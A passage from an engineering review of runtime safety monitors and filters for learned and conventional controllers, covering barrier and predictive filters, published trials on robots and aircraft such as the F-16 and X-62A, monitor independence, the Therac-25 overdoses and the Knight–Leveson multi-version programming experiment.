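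A filter can also leave a machine stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create resting points that attract the system and that the designer never wanted. For example, a robot that heads straight for a charger behind a long wall may stop at the wall. The filter replaces each command towards the charger with a command to stand still, because that is the closest safe action. The robot is safe there, but it needs a planner that looks further ahead to take it around the wall.

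### Predictive filters

Finding a good h is the hard part of the barrier method. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, designers either accept a cautious approximation of the safe region or limit themselves to systems with three or four state variables. A predictive filter needs only a small region that is known to be safe, such as standing still, and looks for a way to get there. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter takes the state and the proposed action at each step and proceeds as follows:

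1. It searches for a sequence of N actions that, according to its model, keeps the system within its limits and ends in the known safe region.
2. If it finds several, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposal, and applies only that first action.
3. If it finds none, it searches for a plan one step shorter than the last successful one, then two steps shorter, and so on at later steps.
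4. If it reaches the end of the last plan without finding a new one, a simple controller keeps the system in the safe region.

With a perfect model, the third step always succeeds because the rest of the previous plan is still valid, as in Black-Box Simplex. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, a predictive filter can adjust the learned controller's command as well as accept or reject it.

In the car example, each action lasts 0.2 seconds. Accelerating for one step and then stopping takes 46.5 metres, so with 60 metres available the filter passes the request unchanged. With 45 metres, it cuts the requested acceleration to about 1.2 metres per second squared, and with 42 metres, it brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared.

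### Filters and switches compared

Hobbs and colleagues classify these methods by three choices. An explicit method works out the safe region in advance, while an implicit one simulates a backup manoeuvre during operation. A zero-order method picks from a few ready-made commands, while a first-order method uses derivatives to calculate how far to change the command. A latched method keeps control until a release condition is met, while an unlatched one returns it as soon as the danger passes. The barrier filter for the car is explicit and first-order, and the basic Simplex switch is explicit and zero-order. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters is an implicit switch, latched until the flight path is clear of the ground.

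The table shows the acceleration, in metres per second squared, that each method allows when the car travels at 20 metres per second and the learned controller commands 3. The predictive filter and the switch both work in steps of 0.2 seconds.

| Distance to wall | Barrier, α = 0.5 | Barrier, α = 1 | Predictive filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 m | −2.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
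| 50 m | −3.8 | −2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 45 m | −4.4 | −3.8 | 1.2 | −5 |
| 42 m | −4.8 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The predictive filter intervenes almost as late as the switch, but its response is graded. A barrier filter with α = 5 would give nearly the same figures, because both would let the car use up its whole margin in a single 0.2-second step.

Hobbs and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated explicit and implicit versions of the switch and the barrier filter. The vehicle started at rest, and its controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. All four methods kept the vehicle within similar regions, and the barrier filters were slightly more cautious.

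The methods differ more in what they require of the engineer and the hardware.

| | Shield | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Jumps between listed actions | Gradual if α is moderate | Graded, but late | Jumps to the fallback |
| Work at each step | Table lookup | A formula or small optimisation | Optimisation of a whole plan | A comparison or a simulated path |
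| Needed in advance | Rule and rough model | Model and h | Model and a small safe region | Model, fallback and usually its recoverable region |
| If no safe action exists | Cannot happen while the model holds | Needs a separate backup | Follows the rest of the last plan | Applies the fallback anyway |
| Simple hardware | Easy if the table is small | Easy for one command | Difficult | Easy if the region is simple |

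For the car, the barrier filter needs only a few multiplications, a couple of divisions and a comparison, so it can run on the cheapest microcontroller. The water tank's shield would fit in a few kilobytes of memory, but shields grow quickly because the number of states in the model is multiplied by the number in the rule. Predictive filters are harder to run on small processors. Jäger and colleagues warn that when a command's effect isn't proportional to its size, even a barrier filter has to solve a harder kind of optimisation problem, and it is difficult to guarantee that the calculation will finish on time.

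Engineers disagree about how smooth barrier filters are in practice. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which the filtered command changes continuously with the state, and Hobbs and colleagues conclude that this eliminates chattering. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as one of the main drawbacks of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Tuning probably explains part of the difference, since a continuous command can still shake a car badly if it changes steeply enough with the state. In the car example at 20 metres per second, an error of 0.2 metres in the measured distance shifts the limit by 0.05 metres per second squared when α = 1, but by 2.5 when α = 50.

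### When the optimisation has no solution

Suppose a lorry pulls out 38 metres ahead of the car and stops. At 20 metres per second the margin h is now −2 metres, and with α = 1 the filter calculates that the car must brake at 5.5 metres per second squared. The brakes can deliver only 5, so no command meets the condition. Two constraints can also conflict. If a barrier for the road ahead requires braking of at least 2.5, and another, for a lorry close behind, allows no more than 1, no command satisfies both.

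The software must not just return an error at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller, so the designer still needs something like the Simplex fallback. For the car, full braking is the obvious choice because it at least reduces the speed of the crash.

The predictive filter cannot reuse its last plan when an unexpected disturbance makes that plan invalid. In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore let the filter violate its limits, but by as little as possible. It first calculates the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, then looks for the action closest to the proposed one among plans with no larger violations. This relaxed problem always has a solution, but the solution may not lead back to safety. To bring the system back, they make the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan and add a barrier function at its end. They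 prove that, without further disturbances, the violation measure then falls from step to step and the system returns towards the safe region. They tested the method only in simulation, including on a vehicle model.

### Filters that rely on learned models

All these guarantees assume a model of the system. When that model has to be learned, the filter can usually guarantee safety only with some probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger define safety as meeting every limit at every step with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. They surround each predicted path with a tube that should contain the real one, and tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. Their filter also keeps its plans away from conditions where the model has too little data.

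The 95% figure reflects uncertainty about the machine's true characteristics, which stay the same from trip to trip. If they fall within the remaining 5%, the machine may break its limits every time the same situation occurs, so the figure doesn't mean 95 safe trips in every 100. It is also only as accurate as the engineers' estimate of what those characteristics might be.

Recent work has not removed this weakness. In their 2026 review of the methods, Jäger and colleagues call constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators an open problem, and note that researchers have begun to use machine learning for it. A neural network can propose an h, but the guarantee applies only if someone proves that h meets the barrier condition throughout the region. Testing h at even a million points does not prove this, because the condition could fail between them.

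Learned perception weakens the guarantee too. Zheng and colleagues suggest attaching statistical error bounds, which vary with conditions, to a perception model's outputs. To get such a bound, engineers measure the model's errors on test data and choose a value that covers, say, 95% of them. If the bound on distance is 5 metres, the filter subtracts 5 metres from its reading. At a measured 60 metres with α = 1, the car then has to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, whereas it could hold its speed if the reading were exact.

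The bound applies to one reading at a time, under conditions like those of the test. At ten readings a second, a camera's error would exceed a 95% bound about once every two seconds on average. Many of those errors would be brief and harmless, but a model that fails to recognise a dark lorry may get every reading wrong until the vehicle hits it. Zheng and colleagues also want perception components to report when their outputs are too uncertain to be useful, so that the runtime protection can respond, but this helps only if the components can detect that uncertainty.

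### Filters during training

A filter can also run during training, so that a controller learning by trial and error doesn't wreck the machine. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learned to drive around a block. Without a filter, it was still hitting walls at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.

If the shield prevents every crash, the controller doesn't learn what causes them. When the shield replaces "accelerate" with "brake", the designer has to decide what the controller should learn about "accelerate". The designer can either penalise the rejected action, which teaches the controller to avoid it, or give it the reward that braking earned. In the second case, the controller has no reason to prefer braking, because both proposals lead to the same result.

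With the second option, the car's controller could learn to always request full acceleration and leave the braking to the filter, and still finish training without a crash. If someone then removed the filter when the car was 60 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, the car would hit the wall at about 27.6 metres per second, or 99 km/h. Penalties make this less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalties cannot guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. The filter therefore has to stay on after training under either option.

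Penalties can also reduce performance. In one of the paper's tests, a robot had to visit two areas of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only a shielded version that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route.

Even if nobody ever removes the filter, a controller that relies on it is a problem because the filter has to act more often. The first section's bound of one harmful event in ten million hours assumed at most one demand in 1,000 hours. A controller that leaves its braking to the filter might create a demand every minute. With the same interlock, which misses at most one demand in 10,000, the bound rises to one harmful event in about 167 hours (a week) of continuous running.

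Designers can detect a controller's reliance on the filter by counting how often the filter changes a command, which Hobbs and colleagues list among their measures of a filter's performance. They can also run the trained controller in a simulator while the filter records its corrections without applying them. The crash rate in that test is evidence about the controller itself, because a low crash rate with the filter on may be due only to the filter.

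## What have trials with learned controllers found?

In published trials, monitors have mostly kept learned controllers within their limits, but those controllers have rarely tested the monitors hard. In the largest recent trial on a robot, the monitor intervened 305 times against a conventional controller that the researchers had sabotaged and three times against the learned controller.

### A pendulum and a rover

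In 2025, Nesti and colleagues built the Simplex architecture around neural networks on two laboratory machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and soon falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. The untrusted part was a network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the fallback was a standard linear controller. The monitor measured how close the pendulum was to the edge of an ellipsoid of recoverable states, on a scale where the edge is 1. It switched to the fallback at 1 and back to the network at 0.1.

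When the team pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network. The paper reports one episode, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate.

To save computing time, the monitor also checks the current state instead of predicting the next one. The team justified this by arguing that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. They simulated the fallback from points along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. They acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee recovery from every point.

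Timing was also tight, with the trip from the sensors through the network and back taking up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. If the network's output is late, the monitor switches to the fallback, so a delay reduces performance but doesn't let the rod fall.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. Its network, trained by trial and error in simulation, used three distances from a laser scanner to set speed and steering. The monitor defined three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when one was in the middle zone. When an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop, much like a latched fault.

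The team set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. They sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover finished the course without stopping because the monitor slowed it in the bends.

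In normal driving, the monitor had little effect. The network could not command more than 1 metre per second, so the outer two zones did not constrain it. The side zones are the weak point. Large ones would have caused many nuisance trips in a corridor 2 metres wide, so the team made them smaller, partly because the network drove slowly. The simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover survived the one run reported, but an interlock shouldn't rely on good behaviour from the controller it is meant to bound.

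### A robot with two fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it might on a pavement. Their monitor chooses between two versions of a path-following fallback. The slower one drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the faster one drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually gets back to the path sooner. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the main controller's command will take the robot, and it intervenes if neither fallback could recover from there.

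In most tests, the main controller was the same path follower with a deliberate fault that reversed its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs using the equations behind the safety proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the monitor looked only one step ahead. Combining the fallbacks let the faulty controller keep control a little longer. It drifted 0.44 metres on average before the monitor stepped in, compared with 0.41 for the slower fallback alone and 0.39 for the faster one alone.

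The real robot behaved very differently. The table totals the results for all three fallback arrangements (slow, fast and combined) on circles of three sizes.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The robot strayed as much as 11 metres from its path with the setting that had never failed in simulation. The proof was correct for its equations, but the equations left out wheel slip and the motors' response time. The team compensated by making the system look further ahead, and chose how far by trial and error. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead had appeared to be enough in a more realistic simulator, and it was almost enough on the real robot.

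All three violations with a 0.5-second lookahead happened when the monitor had the combined fallbacks and switched directly to the faster one, so the feature that had improved performance in simulation reduced safety on the real robot. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead prevented every violation, but the monitor then intervened so early that the robot never used the outer third of its permitted width. By the rule of three, 70 interventions without a violation support a failure rate below about 4% per intervention, a much higher limit than the one in 10,000 assumed in the first section.

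Some of the interventions were probably unnecessary. The team injected 5 to 10 faults on each circle for each arrangement, but in one case the monitor intervened 28 times. The extra interventions could be nuisance trips or repeated takeovers during a single fault, and the paper doesn't separate the two. It identifies one nuisance trip, caused by a jump in the planned path. To avoid others, the team had the monitor estimate curvature from a long stretch of the path. This filters out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend and so delay a necessary intervention.

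Finally, the team gave control to a neural network that had learned to copy a person's driving. Over three runs on an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Apart from activations at the start and finish, where the path data jumped, the monitor intervened once per run, for about a second, on the last sharp bend. It isn't clear that the network needed the help, because the robot was never halfway to its limit and the paper gives no comparison without the monitor.

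### Retraining after each intervention

A monitor's interventions show where a learned controller is weak, and engineers can use them to improve it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) did this in simulation in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. While the fallback is in control, their network keeps proposing actions, which the machine does not carry out. A simulator predicts the result of each proposed action, and the training algorithm heavily penalises any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region.

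One test used a small rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor switched to the fallback when the next step would put the rover closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus 21 centimetres. The fallback stopped the rover, turned it to a random safe heading and drove it until the network could resume. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining.

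The team then ran the network without protection from 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever it proposed an unrecoverable action.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million extra steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the situations in which the network was failing. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the network may partly have learned the layout of the course.

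The second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off. Insulin can't be taken back once given, so the monitor has to act before the patient's blood sugar falls too low. The team started with a deliberately undertrained network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. This is a big improvement, but the network was very poor at the start and the model of the patient was simplified.

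A third experiment, with a simulated pendulum, bears on whether controllers come to rely on their filters. Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and learning only from the replacement. They trained others by penalising the unrecoverable action. When tested without a filter, the networks that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, typically within the first 15 of 500 steps, while the penalised networks never did. Two different training algorithms gave the same result.

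*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) continues this work with a different switching rule. It recommends retraining on the actions the fallback takes, because this needs no simulator.

Retraining leaves the safety proof intact, but engineers have to measure the demand rate again.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing developed an experimental system in which a neural network finds a runway's centreline in camera images and uses it to steer a taxiing aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran an automated search in a flight simulator for conditions that would make the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on those cases fixed several of them,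 but not all.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a way to bound such a network without fixing it. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One uses GPS, another detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up acceleration measurements. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate available, and a contingency manager orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The designers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

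The "slow" command makes nuisance trips less harmful, because an aircraft that stops on a runway is itself a hazard. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training images, so the aircraft can resume normal speed once the network is likely to be reliable again.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is a better test than reversed steering because learned controllers do fail when the light changes. But Cofer presents examples, apparently from a simulator, without a count of runs, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the work as a demonstration. Cofer also asks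 whether designers can always make the monitors and the fallback simpler to verify than the network. A GPS check is clearly simpler to verify, but it is less clear that image processing is.

The next project flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the paper on this test by Cofer and colleagues.

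### The F-16 system that overrides its pilot

The best-known override in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects against human error, mainly when pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

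The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that it counted two of the incidents as saves because the pilots, who regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, would have acted too late on their own.

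Designers of the collision avoidance system worried most about nuisance trips, because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the system's priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot and to prevent collisions. To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the team had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

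The results gave designers a "nuisance budget", the time between the earliest recovery that pilots would accept and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. With a budget of 1.5 seconds, for example, an aircraft descending at 150 metres per second has a margin of 225 metres, and all the errors in its position, the map and the predicted path have to fit within it. Earlier designs set their limits by height, but time works better because, at the same height, a pilot in a shallow descent has far longer to react than one in a steep descent.

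Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later reduced nuisance trips further by adjusting the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system also has to stay inactive in certain conditions, including landing, aerial refuelling, very low speed and the failure of a supporting subsystem.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about one in 560 in situations like those staged. In interviews with Lyons and colleagues, 15 test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms.

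The basic method would work equally well with a learned controller, because predicting a crash does not require knowing who is flying. The system's record with human pilots applies less well. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning and acts only after a human pilot normally would. That delay suits a skilled pilot, who seldom needs help and dislikes interference. A learned controller has no comfort limit, so designers could make the system act earlier and prioritize preventing collisions over avoiding interference. They would also have to cover landing and the other exceptions, for which the F-16 relies on its pilot.

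Protection for a learned controller would also need a higher coverage target. Designers aimed to prevent about 98% of the ground collisions seen in the past. If a learned controller needed its protection to intervene once every 1,000 hours, and the protection missed 2% of those cases, the aircraft would crash about once every 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the target rate in the first section.

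Like learned controllers, pilots can also come to rely on the system. Two arrows on the cockpit display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground.

### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights with learned agents in control, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The programme ended with mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from billions of simulations, which at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added such a rule before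 the live flights.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety analysis for a proposed flight test of a neural controller, describes the protection the aircraft already had. Experiments must stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves room for a recovery. If an experiment goes beyond that range, a "safety trip" turns off the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot can also take over at any time.

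The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The Air Force upgraded the computers to run learned agents but left the trips unchanged. The test school's chief pilot, Bill Gray, credited them with keeping every flight test in the lowest risk category, even with "completely unproven robots" flying the aircraft. This is probably the clearest example of an existing interlock making it acceptable to test a learned controller on a dangerous machine.

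Edwards Air Force Base says that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted. If the trips never acted, the flights provide evidence about the agents but little evidence about the protection.

In September 2024, the same aircraft flew with a safety filter that gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points on five flights, some with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft between an altitude floor and ceiling 4,000 feet apart while the pilot tried to fly through both.

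The limit on g-force was less exact. The filter held its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, which in the team's simplified model guarantees that the aircraft also stays in that range. The real aircraft, like the delivery robot, behaved slightly differently from its model and overshot by fractions of a g.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Trial | Setting | Main controller | Interventions | Safety limit broken? | Nuisance trips |
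|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues | Laboratory | Learned | A few shown | No | Not counted |
| Jäger and colleagues, circles | Real robot | Conventional, with faults | 305 | 66 times | One identified |
| Jäger and colleagues, test track | Real robot | Learned | 3 | No | Not counted |
| Phan and colleagues, rover | Simulation | Learned | In 456 of 10,000 runs | None reported | Not counted |
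| Phan and colleagues, pancreas | Simulation | Learned | In 250 of 10,000 runs | None reported | Not counted |
| Cofer, taxiing | Apparently simulation | Learned, badly trained | A few shown | None reported | Not counted |
| F-16, testing | Flight | Human | 1,670 | None reported | Limit set with pilots |
| F-16, in service | Flight | Human | 11 or 12 aircraft saved | Not in the count | Not in the count |
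| X-62A, learned agents | Flight | Learned | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |
| Singletary and colleagues | Flight | Human | 14 test points | g-limit, slightly | Not counted |

The strongest evidence from real machines comes from trials with human pilots and sabotaged conventional controllers. Learned controllers triggered hundreds of interventions only in simulation, where the monitor's model of the machine can be exactly right. The delivery robot trial shows how much the model's accuracy matters.

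Most of the demands were also staged. Reversed steering is sudden and obvious, but a learned controller might drift slowly or misread its surroundings in a way that also misleads the monitor. Such failures could be harder to catch, and a high success rate against reversed steering is weak evidence that the monitor would detect them.

The F-16's service record comes from real emergencies, but it counts only the system's eleven saves and not any times it failed when needed, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. Only the trial on circles counted late interventions in any detail, and it found 66.

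Trials could fill these gaps with fairly little extra work. Researchers could record the machine's state at each intervention, then run the learned controller from that state in a simulator. If the simulated machine stays within its limits, the intervention was probably a nuisance trip. To find missed demands, researchers need a separate way to measure whether the machine broke a limit, such as a camera above the test track, because a monitor with the wrong position for the machine will also log the wrong position.

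## When is a monitor independent enough?

A monitor is independent enough when faults that could both make the controller dangerous and stop the monitor from acting are rare enough to meet the safety target. The harm rate calculation in the first section relied on this independence.

No test can establish independence at very low failure rates, so engineers have to break it into parts that they can inspect.

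### What a monitor can share with its controller

| Part | How sharing it can defeat the monitor | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and power | A frozen processor stops both programs | Halt the controller's processor, then cut each power supply, and see whether the safe state follows |
| Sensors | One wrong reading misleads both | Trace every measurement the monitor uses back to its source |
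| Path to the actuator | The trip command passes through the part that has failed | Force the forbidden output on and see whether a trip ends it |
| Software and tools | A shared library or compiler puts the same bug in both | Compare the libraries, compilers and code generators |
| Specification | Both correctly follow a wrong requirement | Ask someone else to derive the monitor's limits from the hazards |
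| Configuration | One wrong file or stolen password changes both | List everyone and everything that can change the monitor's settings |
| Maintenance staff | One technician makes the same mistake on both | Look at who services each device, and when |

The signal monitor is largely independent in its path to the actuator, because it cuts the lamps' power instead of relying on the timing computer to turn them off. Its sensing is less independent, since its separate cable still carries readings from circuits inside the switch packs. The specification is also a weak point, because an engineer who wrongly believes that two movements can run together may put the same error into both the timing plan and the table of permitted pairs.

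A controller and monitor can safely share a part if every failure of that part produces the safe state. A complete loss of shared power meets this condition if it trips the system. But the voltage can also drop only partway, and a processor running on too little voltage may behave unpredictably. This is a good reason for the signal monitor's separate check on the 24-volt supply.

### What separate hardware adds

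A monitor that runs on the controller's computer depends on the operating system to give it processor time and protect its memory. If the learned controller uses up the processor time or a driver crashes, the monitor may act late or not at all. Verifying the monitor's program does not prevent these failures. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that even formally verified application-level protection remains exposed to errors in the operating system, the microprocessor and the software between them.

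They removed that dependence in System-Level Simplex by designing the hardware and software together and having a program generate the circuits from a checked description of the system. When they injected faults into the controller and operating system of a balancing pendulum, the protection still worked. They also applied the design to a heart pacemaker, which must keep working after a fault because it has no safe state to stop in. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture…*, Bak (2009) used model checking, an automated search through a design's possible states, to verify the decision logic for an industrial machine before turning that logic into a circuit.

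Putting the monitor on separate hardware means that it no longer shares a processor, or much of its software, with the controller. This doesn't help if the sensor is wrong or someone has set the wrong limit, because the separate circuit will still use that reading or limit. A monitor on the same computer is still useful because it can catch bad commands from the learned controller, which are probably more common than operating system crashes. However, it can't fail less often than the computer it runs on.

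### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine in which software replaced many of the hardware interlocks of an earlier model. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

The machine could treat a shallow tumour with electrons, or fire the electrons at a metal target to make X-rays for a deeper tumour. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into place to spread the beam, and for X-rays it moved in the target and filter. The danger was running the X-ray current with neither the target nor the filter in its path.

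On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. The machine could run without its computer, which was added only for convenience. For the later Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. A single programmer wrote the code, which evolved from that of earlier models. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

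The hospital's physicist estimated that the first known victim, in Marietta, Georgia, received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The machine stopped so often that operators normally just pressed the key to proceed, and this operator did so repeatedly until it locked. That patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

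AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, changed the switch logic and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not fit one. The third overdose happened in Yakima, Washington, that December.

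The cause emerged in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software missed any change of mode. One part of the program therefore positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second and died five months later. The display had shown too small a dose because the overdose itself made the chambers that measured the beam read low.

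Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second Tyler patient received an overdose and died of it within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same bug. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, its fuses and breakers had been tripping since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning to use it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing entries. The hardware had kept the beam off every time, but the bug went unnoticed because people treated each trip as an electrical nuisance. If people reset a trip without asking why it happened, they can leave in place a fault that becomes dangerous when a later design drops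 the interlock.

The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. The program added one to this variable on every pass, and because the variable was a single byte, it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes, so the program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the turntable in the position for an alignment light. This patient also died of complications related to the overdose, although he already had terminal cancer. The check was in the same program as the fault, so a one-line mistake could disable it.

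AECL's final corrections in 1987 included a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the cause. A US Food and Drug Administration official wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the new hardware and software protection would prevent another catastrophe.

Leveson and Turner object to blaming the Therac-25 accidents on two bugs. AECL also followed up reports of injuries badly, and its software practices seem to have been poor. Leveson and Turner advise keeping the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. That may not be enough if a computer operates the interlock. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

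### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as a monitor written by a second team would need to. It used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.

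Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program, which had already been run on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. Programs written in different places also failed together. One Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program failed on, though less than one shared failure would be expected if the two were independent.

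About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others accounted for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, and people working separately get them wrong in the same way.

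The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable together than independence predicts, not that they are useless. An earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in their specification. A faulty specification could have misled all 27 programmers at once.

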